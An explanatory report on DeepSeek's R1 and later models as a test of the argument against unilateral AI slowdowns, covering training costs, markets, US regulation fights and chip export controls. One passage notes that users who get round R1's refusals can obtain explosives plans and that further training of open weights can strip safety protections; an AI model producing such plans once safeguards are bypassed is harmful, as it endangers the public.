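# DeepSeek's 2025 releases as a test of fears about less cautious rivals

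## The fear of a less careful rival, and what DeepSeek released in 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, which the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier. DeepSeek charged little for using R1 and also put the model online for anyone to download. A week later American technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in a day, and R1 became a favourite example in an older argument about whether AI developers can slow down without falling behind rivals.

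In a unilateral slowdown, a developer (or a country) that thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe slows its own work while others carry on. The argument against this is roughly that if a less careful rival is close behind, that rival will soon have the most capable systems in the world. Everyone would then face the same dangers a few months later at best, from a less careful source, and the careful developer would have lost influence.

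Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has built this reasoning into its own rules. Its earlier safety policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer makes that promise unconditionally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now commits to its full recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

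A company that sells AI has an obvious commercial reason to like an argument for continuing to build it. Still, the argument stands or falls on facts about the rival, and it contains four claims that evidence can test:

1. The rival is close behind. Its best models match the frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly released, after only a short delay.
2. The rival is less careful. It would build or release equally capable AI with weaker safety measures.
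3. The rival would keep advancing if the leaders slowed down.
4. The rival's releases put dangerous abilities in many hands.

The argument against slowing down holds only if the rival is close behind, careless and able to advance on its own. If a careless rival is five years behind, the leaders have years to spend on safety. A close rival that is just as careful can overtake them without making the technology more dangerous, though many people in Washington would object for other reasons. And a rival that advances by studying the leaders' models may well slow down when they do. The claim about releases matters regardless of whether anyone slows down. Once a developer has published a model for download, nobody can take it back, and an ability that was dangerous when only the leader had it is still dangerous when a free model offers it a year later.

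### A hedge fund's research company

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University and in 2015 co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer model. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China, and in 2023 it turned its AI research group into a separate company. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the fund paid for everything because outside investors saw no business model. (They came round in the end: DeepSeek raised $7 billion in May 2026.)

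Liang said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the new company had nothing to do with finance, and that the fund had picked artificial general intelligence (AGI) as probably one of the hardest things it could attempt next. AGI usually means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In July 2024 he told the same Chinese business outlet that AGI was the company's destination. That interview, translated in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, also contains his reasons for giving the models away. He argued that secrecy protects a company only for a while, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. In his view, a team that knows how to innovate is a lasting advantage, and that team loses nothing by publishing and earns respect. He promised not to switch to closed models. Asked about fundraising, he said that the obstacle was bans on advanced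 chips and had never been money.

ChinaTalk's editors noticed that DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". The omission is suggestive, but a mission statement is poor evidence of how a company behaves, whether or not it mentions safety.

The releases that matter here are these:

- **December 2024:** V3, a general-purpose chat model and the base on which DeepSeek built R1.
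- **20 January 2025:** R1, together with six smaller models trained on its outputs.
- **28 May 2025:** R1-0528, an update with higher scores on some tests.
- **21 August 2025:** V3.1, a single model that can either answer directly or reason first.
- **1 December 2025:** V3.2, which processes long texts more cheaply, and a variant for harder reasoning called V3.2-Speciale.
- **2026:** the successors V4 (preview on 24 April) and V4.1 (10 September).

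### What kind of thing R1 is

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long stretch of working, trying approaches and checking them, before it answers. An ordinary language model starts its answer at once. DeepSeek produced this behaviour in R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure closely enough to follow. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics, and writes 16 attempts at it. A simple program marks each attempt for correctness and for layout. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

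*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0 (leaving layout aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from an earlier version of itself. If all 16 attempts fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a strong model to start from, as the research group Epoch AI stresses in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Epoch thinks having V3 was most of the difficulty.

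R1-Zero, the first model that DeepSeek trained this way, saw no worked examples of human reasoning during this training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew longer without anyone asking for length. The reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training, including training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

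R1 narrowly beat o1 on the AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) and on a test of repairing real software (49.2% to 48.9%). o1 led on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and by more on factual recall (47.0% to 30.1%). Epoch AI counted 11 tests on which DeepSeek gave scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on 6. Because DeepSeek picked the tests, Epoch guessed that o1 was still somewhat better overall.

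DeepSeek released R1 with open weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and R1 has 671 billion of them. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model in private and train it further, and Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek warn that such training could undo its safety protections. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, filter requests and cut a customer off. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 10.9 million times by September 2025. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, but Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) points out that virtually no AI developer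 does.

The six smaller models came from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and used them to train models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Though the six have only 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, they gained much of R1's reasoning ability with no reinforcement learning of their own. Distillation is therefore a cheap way to spread an ability to small models that many people can run, and for a lagging developer to copy a leading one. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models this way.

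### What the $5.576 million paid for

Most people who heard of DeepSeek in January 2025 also heard that its training cost was about $6 million. That figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the R1 stage only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The company calculated both figures by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for export to China.

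| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 stage in total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

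The V3 figure is credible, although some observers suspected that DeepSeek had made it up. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's chips could do this in the stated time while running at about 23% of their theoretical speed, which is if anything a low rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

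The January 2025 R1 paper gave no cost for the model, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out to hide how many chips it had. Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million, but warned that its biggest uncertainty was how many attempts the model wrote at each step. Epoch had assumed 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each. The later paper gives 32 questions with 16 attempts each, so a cost well below Epoch's estimate is not surprising.

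The figures, then, are believable for the chip time of the runs that produced the finished models. DeepSeek states in its report that the V3 total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out salaries, and it assumes the chips were rented at $2 an hour, although DeepSeek ran its own cluster, which had to be bought first. The R1 table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out the time the team spent on A100 chips preparing with a smaller model.

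Outside estimates of the total cost are several hundred times larger. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending on chips at more than $500 million, the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. These estimates rest on a proprietary model of the chip market, and they overstate what V3 and R1 cost because they include machines that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer and that were also used for trading. But developing the models surely cost more than the final training run alone. One key idea in V3, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text, took a team months of work and experiments before any final run could use it.

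DeepSeek's $5.6 million is useful for judging how efficiently it trained when compared with the same kind of figure for an American model. Patel and colleagues put that figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, so the gap is real but less astonishing. The figure in the hundreds of millions is a better guide to what it takes to become a rival of this kind, because it includes the cost of finding out what works. A newcomer in 2026 faces a cost between the two, because DeepSeek has published much of what it found out.

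People also confused DeepSeek's costs with its prices. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. Under either explanation, the 27-fold difference in price does not mean R1 was 27 times cheaper to build or run.

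### The market shock of 27 January

Nvidia, whose chips nearly all the leading developers used, closed down 16.86% on Monday 27 January 2025. The fall erased $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts writes that investors panicked because they concluded that a competitive model needed less computing power, and that American companies faced stiffer Chinese competition, than they had assumed.

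The timing is odd if the shock was about technical news, because the V3 report, with its $5.576 million figure, had been public for about a month and R1 had been out for a week. By that Monday, however, DeepSeek's chatbot had also become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Many investors were probably reacting to the attention and to a cost figure that they mistook for the total cost. Nvidia itself praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement". Within days, Patel and colleagues were arguing that cheaper AI would raise demand for chips, and they cited rising prices for the use of Nvidia's H100 as a sign that it already had. The fall in the share price is good evidence that investors were surprised, but much weaker evidence of how close DeepSeek was to the frontier.

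### Why the episode is an imperfect test

The fear is about what happens when a careful leader slows down, and no leading developer had done so by January 2025. The day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on computing infrastructure. R1 therefore shows a Chinese company catching up with leaders that had not slowed down and whose work it could study. It is only indirect evidence of what the company would have done without them. Anthropic similarly concedes in its 2026 policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for.

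The models of 2025 were also too weak to cause the catastrophes that motivate proposals to slow down. R1 could not use a search engine or even a calculator, and Guo and colleagues report that it had not improved much on V3 at software engineering, because they had done little reinforcement learning there. They also warn that a user who got round its refusals could obtain plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. That is a real harm, but a much smaller one than helping an amateur start a pandemic or escaping human control. The releases can show how fast open weights spread and how easily safeguards are removed, but not what a company like DeepSeek would do with a model it believed to be catastrophically dangerous, since it never had one. A developer that is casual when little is at stake might or might not become careful later.

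Another difficulty is that DeepSeek is one of many possible rivals. Roberts noted in early 2025 that its pursuit of AGI was the exception in China, where most companies were competing to sell practical products. By November 2026, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which had trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. If DeepSeek turned out to be scrupulous, an American developer would learn little about the others. A developer weighing a slowdown has to think about the least careful company that is close enough to matter, which may not be DeepSeek.

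## The case that DeepSeek made slowing down too risky

On the evening of the crash in Nvidia's share price, Donald Trump told Republican lawmakers in Florida that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call" for American industry. He also reminded them that he had revoked President Joe Biden's AI regulations a week earlier, according to The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’*. Meyer (2025) reports in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought R1 proved Trump right to revoke the regulations, because they had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But Meyer adds that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

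Trump had scrapped Biden's AI rules before most of Washington had heard of R1, so DeepSeek did not cause that change. But it gave existing opponents of regulation a much better argument, which they made in full over the next ten weeks.

The argument started from the claim that America's lead had become too small to waste. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote in the company's March submission to the White House that R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but that it showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Adam Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, went further in April, at a House hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Ten months earlier he had told Congress that America was lucky not to have to worry about a Chinese surprise, but he now testified that China had caught up. He noted that Alibaba, Tencent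 and Manus, all Chinese companies, had launched strong systems within two months of R1. Those launches strengthen his case, since a single impressive release could have been a fluke.

If the lead over rivals is small, being cautious risks losing it. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told an audience of foreign leaders that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he added, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. He also warned against the cheap, subsidised technology that authoritarian regimes export. He named neither DeepSeek nor China in that passage, but R1 had been released only three weeks earlier, and few listeners can have missed the connection.

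Thierer expected China to make promises about AI and carry on regardless. In essays attached to his testimony, he compared proposed AI safety treaties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated by secretly developing biological weapons on a massive scale. If he is right, an agreement between the United States and China to slow down would in practice slow only the United States.

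Both men also had reasons besides accidents to fear a Chinese lead. Lehane warned that the Chinese state could demand users' data from DeepSeek or compel it to manipulate its models, and that those models were more likely to help with crimes such as identity fraud. Thierer worried that censorship would spread along with Chinese software, because R1 leaves out what the Communist Party forbids. OpenAI overstated the case by calling DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, given that a hedge fund had paid for the company. But the worry that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to act applies regardless of who funded it.

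### When is a slowdown worth the risk?

None of these people put numbers on the argument. One can still write its core as a comparison of two risks, using four quantities:

- *c* is the chance that the careful leader causes a catastrophe if it carries on at full speed.
- *d* is the amount by which slowing down would reduce that chance.
- *r* is the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe if it leads instead.
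- *p* is the added chance that the rival takes the lead because the leader slowed down.

If the leader carries on, the risk is *c*. If it slows down, it either loses the lead (with probability *p*), and the risk becomes *r*, or keeps it, and the risk falls to *c* − *d*. Slowing down therefore pays only if

(1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*) + *pr* < *c*

which rearranges to

*p* < *d* ÷ (*r* − *c* + *d*)

Suppose a slowdown would cut the leader's risk from 10% to 6%. If the rival's risk is 20%, the threshold is 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%, so the leader should slow down if it thinks doing so would add less than a 29% chance of losing the lead. If the rival's risk is only 12%, the threshold rises to 4 ÷ 6, or about 67%. A leader whose rival is only slightly more dangerous should therefore slow down even if it is more likely than not to be overtaken.

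The table gives the threshold for other values, with the leader's risk fixed at 10%.

| Rival's risk (*r*) | Slowdown cuts risk by 4 points | Slowdown cuts risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 67% | 33% |
| 20% | 29% | 9% |
| 50% | 9% | 2% |

People who favoured racing could accept all of this and still say that DeepSeek had raised *p*, since a leader only about four months ahead can't pause for a year and expect to stay in front. The right-hand column matters too, because someone who doubts that safety researchers would achieve much with the extra time should refuse to accept even a fairly small risk of falling behind.

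However, R1 was much better evidence about *p* than about *r*. Lehane and Thierer thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous mostly because of the Chinese government, and they said less about whether DeepSeek's engineers were careless. In the table, with the larger cut in risk, the threshold more than doubles when the rival's risk falls from 20% to 12%, and nobody in 2025 could measure that risk to within 8 percentage points.

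The formula also leaves out several things, and they don't all push the same way.

The formula's biggest omission is that it counts only the danger from the leader's system, although more than one developer can cause a catastrophe. If the leader and the rival both build powerful AI, with independent risks of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. A slowdown that cuts the leader's risk to 6% lowers the total to about 25%, regardless of who is ahead. The case for racing then depends on the leader doing something useful with its lead, such as defending everyone else against the rival's system.

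The formula also assumes that the rival had no chance of leading without the slowdown. If the rival already had a 20% chance, the 29% threshold drops to about 23%, because slowing down adds no safety in the cases where the leader would have lost anyway.

A two-month pause risks little and probably achieves little, while a three-year pause might achieve a great deal and lose the lead. Because *p* and *d* change together with the length of the pause, a single threshold can't be used to decide how long to slow down, which is the sensible question.

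Finally, the formula includes only catastrophes. People who fear Chinese political power as much as an AI accident can add that fear to *r*, which quickly lowers the threshold no matter how careful the rival is.

### The campaign against state AI laws

In 2025 opponents of regulation used the argument mostly against state regulation. Lehane asked the federal government to protect companies from state rules on frontier model safety if they voluntarily cooperated with it. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Lehane argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. In the R Street Institute's *Don’t let the states derail America’s AI revolution* (2025), Thierer called R1 and Manus's product a "Sputnik moment" and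 concluded that Congress should override state AI laws, or at least suspend new ones for a "learning period".

The idea of a learning period predates R1, though DeepSeek gave it some urgency. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to a May 2024 post by Thierer for R Street, and notes that Google and Amazon help fund the institute.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the proposal by a single vote as part of Trump's budget bill. It barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models or automated decisions for ten years, and Congress offered no federal rules to replace them. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz had blamed Biden's policies for DeepSeek's progress. He kept the clause eligible under the Senate's budget rules by attaching it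 to $500 million of broadband money. In the final version, a state that took any of this money and then regulated AI risked losing its share of a $42.5 billion fund. Cruz's committee called its factsheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race", and a lobbying group that Meta had funded ran advertisements on the same theme.

Fear of China did not hold the Republican party together. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the ban, some because they disliked favours for big technology companies and others because they cared about states' rights. The AI companies split as well. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a patchwork of state laws would be "a real mess", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to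 1. (The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to fail.)

That autumn Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) describes it as a transparency law. The law covers catastrophic risks, including serious injury to more than 50 people and damage of $1 billion, and relies on disclosure instead of audits and a shutdown switch. New York soon copied it. Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year ban into the annual defence bill and failed again. Trump then drafted an executive order that would cut funding to states with laws like SB 53, arguing that America was in a "race with our adversaries". In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, replied that a president cannot nullify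 a state law by executive order.

By the end of 2025, the argument had persuaded the White House and much of the industry but had not persuaded Congress to override the states.

### Would the laws have slowed anyone down?

Critics of the ban said that state laws had no bearing on whether the United States would lose to China, though they mostly didn't dispute that losing would be bad. In a joint letter, eight state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that trillion-dollar companies would not notice the cost of compliance. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues complained that supporters of the ban never estimated that cost. They also expected neither country to keep a lead for long, because both were building the same kinds of models with the same techniques. They pointed out that China regulated AI more than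 the United States did and had caught up anyway. Obsolete gives an example of Chinese regulation from June 2025, when chatbots in China switched off image recognition during the national college entrance exams.

Thierer answered the point about costs when he testified again, to a different House committee. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. By then legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. He argued that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already covered most harms. He also noted that Colorado's governor, a Democrat who had signed one of the strictest state laws, wanted Congress to step in.

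This is a reasonable case for one set of national rules, but it is a weak argument about the frontier. The student in the dorm room is not competing with DeepSeek, which needed a fortune in chips to build its models, and SB 53 is a law about the most advanced models. The claim that state laws conflict also looks weak. When Obsolete's author asked supporters of the ban for laws that required incompatible things, one of them offered 57 different definitions of AI but no conflicting requirements.

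Lehane's point is better, because a Californian law does bind OpenAI and barely affects DeepSeek. But that is true of any domestic law, and the difference affects the race only if compliance takes significant time. Under SB 1047 it might have, since an auditor who found a serious problem could have delayed a release. Publishing safety information, as SB 53 requires, seems unlikely to make a company lose its lead. In the formula, SB 53 has a *p* close to zero and probably a small *d* as well. Because SB 53 would slow companies so little, an argument against slowdowns barely applies to it.

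The comparison with China shows that heavy regulation and fast progress can coexist, which is enough to answer Sacks. But it supports the critics less strongly than they would like, because China might have caught up sooner with fewer rules, and switching off a chatbot feature during exams doesn't delay the training of the next model.

The New Republic also accuses Sacks of inconsistency, because he wanted to let American companies sell advanced chips to China while warning that state laws would make the United States lose the race. Anyone who thinks the race is close enough for a disclosure law to matter should surely worry more about the chip sales, even if Sacks had other reasons for supporting them.

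### China in the slowdown debate of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading American developers proposed a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up, though progress would still seem fast. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that the American lead was narrow.

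Amodei still worried about China. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In terms of the formula, he wanted a slowdown to reduce the leader's risk and chip limits to keep *p* low while it happened. That is a coherent reply to the argument that a slowdown would hand over the lead, provided the chip limits work. But it also gave Beijing an easy reason to refuse to take part. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, concluded that the American companies were protecting their dominance. Vance had voiced much the same suspicion in Paris about big companies that ask for safety rules.

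Trump rejected the idea the next day, during a trip to Ireland. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He said that "we can put guardrails", without describing any, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said wouldn't happen. He also thought that winning would help with the dangers. The case for racing depends on this assumption once several developers can cause a catastrophe, but he did not explain how winning would help.

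Commentators disagreed about what a Chinese lead would mean. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought he had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Those questions also apply to the formula, which treats the lead as something one side has and the other lacks. A rival that scores slightly higher for three months may not have gained anything that matters.

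A joint slowdown would have avoided the risk of slowing down alone, and Trump was about to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. But experts who spoke to Forlini for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) did not expect the two leaders to agree to one. On 24 September, Trump said he foresaw no moves towards guardrails. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he said that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

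Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models. If so, *c* and *r* are partly matters of choice. He also proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside testing, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier.

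DeepSeek was the most prominent example in early 2025, but it is missing from the best-known statements in this debate. Trump spoke in Ireland of beating China and named no Chinese company, and Amodei requested restrictions on China as a whole. This is understandable, since dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models, but it makes the argument harder to test. Anyone can examine DeepSeek's release dates, test scores and safety record, whereas a speaker who says "China" may mean a careless developer, a hostile army or a commercial competitor.

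## The case for and against answering DeepSeek with chip controls

Amodei defended chip controls long before he proposed a slowdown. He published an essay supporting them in the week of the Nvidia crash, when many people thought R1 had made the controls pointless. The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, yet a Chinese company had roughly matched o1.

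The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs these export controls. A company needs a licence to sell a restricted chip to a Chinese customer, and until 2026 the bureau refused licences for the most powerful chips by default. The controls also cover machines for making advanced chips.

### Why Amodei thought DeepSeek was on trend

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects and at lower cost. He used three patterns in how AI develops to argue that this did not weaken the case for controls.

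One is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders helped document at OpenAI. Other things being equal, models improve smoothly as training runs get bigger. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money, which he calls shifting the curve. If an idea doubles efficiency, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Companies value more intelligent models so highly that they put the saving into training better ones, and spend as much as before or more. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that costs were falling by a factor of about 4 a year.

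Occasionally developers also find something new to scale. In 2024 it was reinforcement learning for reasoning, the method behind o1 and R1. Everyone was spending so little on this stage that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for the R1 stage fits this account well. Amodei expected the opportunity to be brief, because the leaders would soon spend hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning and few others could afford to do the same. That forecast looks poor now that dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models.

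He then asked how much V3 should have cost if nothing unusual had happened. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he treated as about a year older. In a year, the cost of matching them should have fallen by about 4 times. But V3 was worse than they were, by what he generously put at a factor of 2, meaning that it was about as good as a model trained with half the money. So

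expected cost of V3 = cost of the older American model ÷ (4 × 2)

and a cost 8 times lower would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $30 million, the formula predicts $3.75 million for V3, less than the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". What was new, in his view, was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

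All three inputs are his estimates, and he declined to give an exact cost for his own model. The table shows how the prediction changes with the inputs.

| Cost of the older American model | Costs fall 4x a year, V3 half as good | Costs fall 4x a year, V3 equally good | Costs fall 1.68x a year, V3 half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | $5.0 million | $6.0 million |
| $30 million | $3.8 million | $7.5 million | $8.9 million |
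| $50 million | $6.3 million | $12.5 million | $14.9 million |

("Half as good" is shorthand for his factor of 2.) Even in the table's least favourable case for him, DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of less than 3. That is an achievement, but far less than doing for $6 million what had cost American companies billions, which was how many people understood the news. His claim that DeepSeek was on trend "at best" is weaker, because it holds in only three of the table's nine cases. All three assume the fast rate and that Claude cost no more than $30 million. At $30 million, the claim holds only if V3 was also the weaker model.

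The calculation also poses a problem for supporters of the controls, because if DeepSeek was on trend after more than two years of controls, they had not yet pushed it off. Amodei explained this by saying that the company had not been short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20), which he guessed was a third to a half of what the major American developers had. He credited DeepSeek's success to talented engineers and did not think the controls had forced them to innovate.

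### A world with one AI power or two

Amodei thought DeepSeek made chip controls more important than they had been a week earlier, because a rival denied a million chips loses more when each chip can do more. He expected AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that American companies would certainly have the chips, and that China's access would depend on how well the US government enforced its rules.

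If China got them, the world would be bipolar, with two countries running what he called "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubted the balance would last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and already had a huge industrial base. If China did not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. They might turn that lead into a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI.

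Smuggling didn't change his mind. He wrote that a billion dollars of chips can go unnoticed, but $10 billion or $100 billion is hard to hide, and a million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle. The controls had never been meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China.

This argument is about power, and the essay doesn't discuss safety research. A developer with a secure lead can slow down and still stay ahead. But a leader can also use its lead to get further ahead, as Amodei described in January 2025, when he hoped that AI would help to build better AI and make the American advantage durable. By November 2026 he wanted a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The chip policy is the same in both cases, so anyone who supports it for the sake of safety needs a further reason to think the leaders will use their lead to slow down.

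Amodei also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and would gain if Chinese developers had fewer chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* unkindly described his position as preferring to live under all-powerful AI owned by Americans rather than by the Chinese. In his defence, he had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 came out. He objected to the government that DeepSeek's researchers answer to, but wrote that he did not regard the researchers themselves as adversaries and that he wanted China to share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

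### Nvidia's case against the controls

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of the controls and had even more money at stake. He told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that "all in all, the export control was a failure". His reason, quoted in Fortune (2025), was that the policy had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had dropped from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. According to the German broadcaster DW, he explained that customers who can't buy the best chip buy the second best.

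According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), Huang used the word "failure" to attack one measure, President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers and blocked China entirely. People have since quoted the word against chip controls of every kind.

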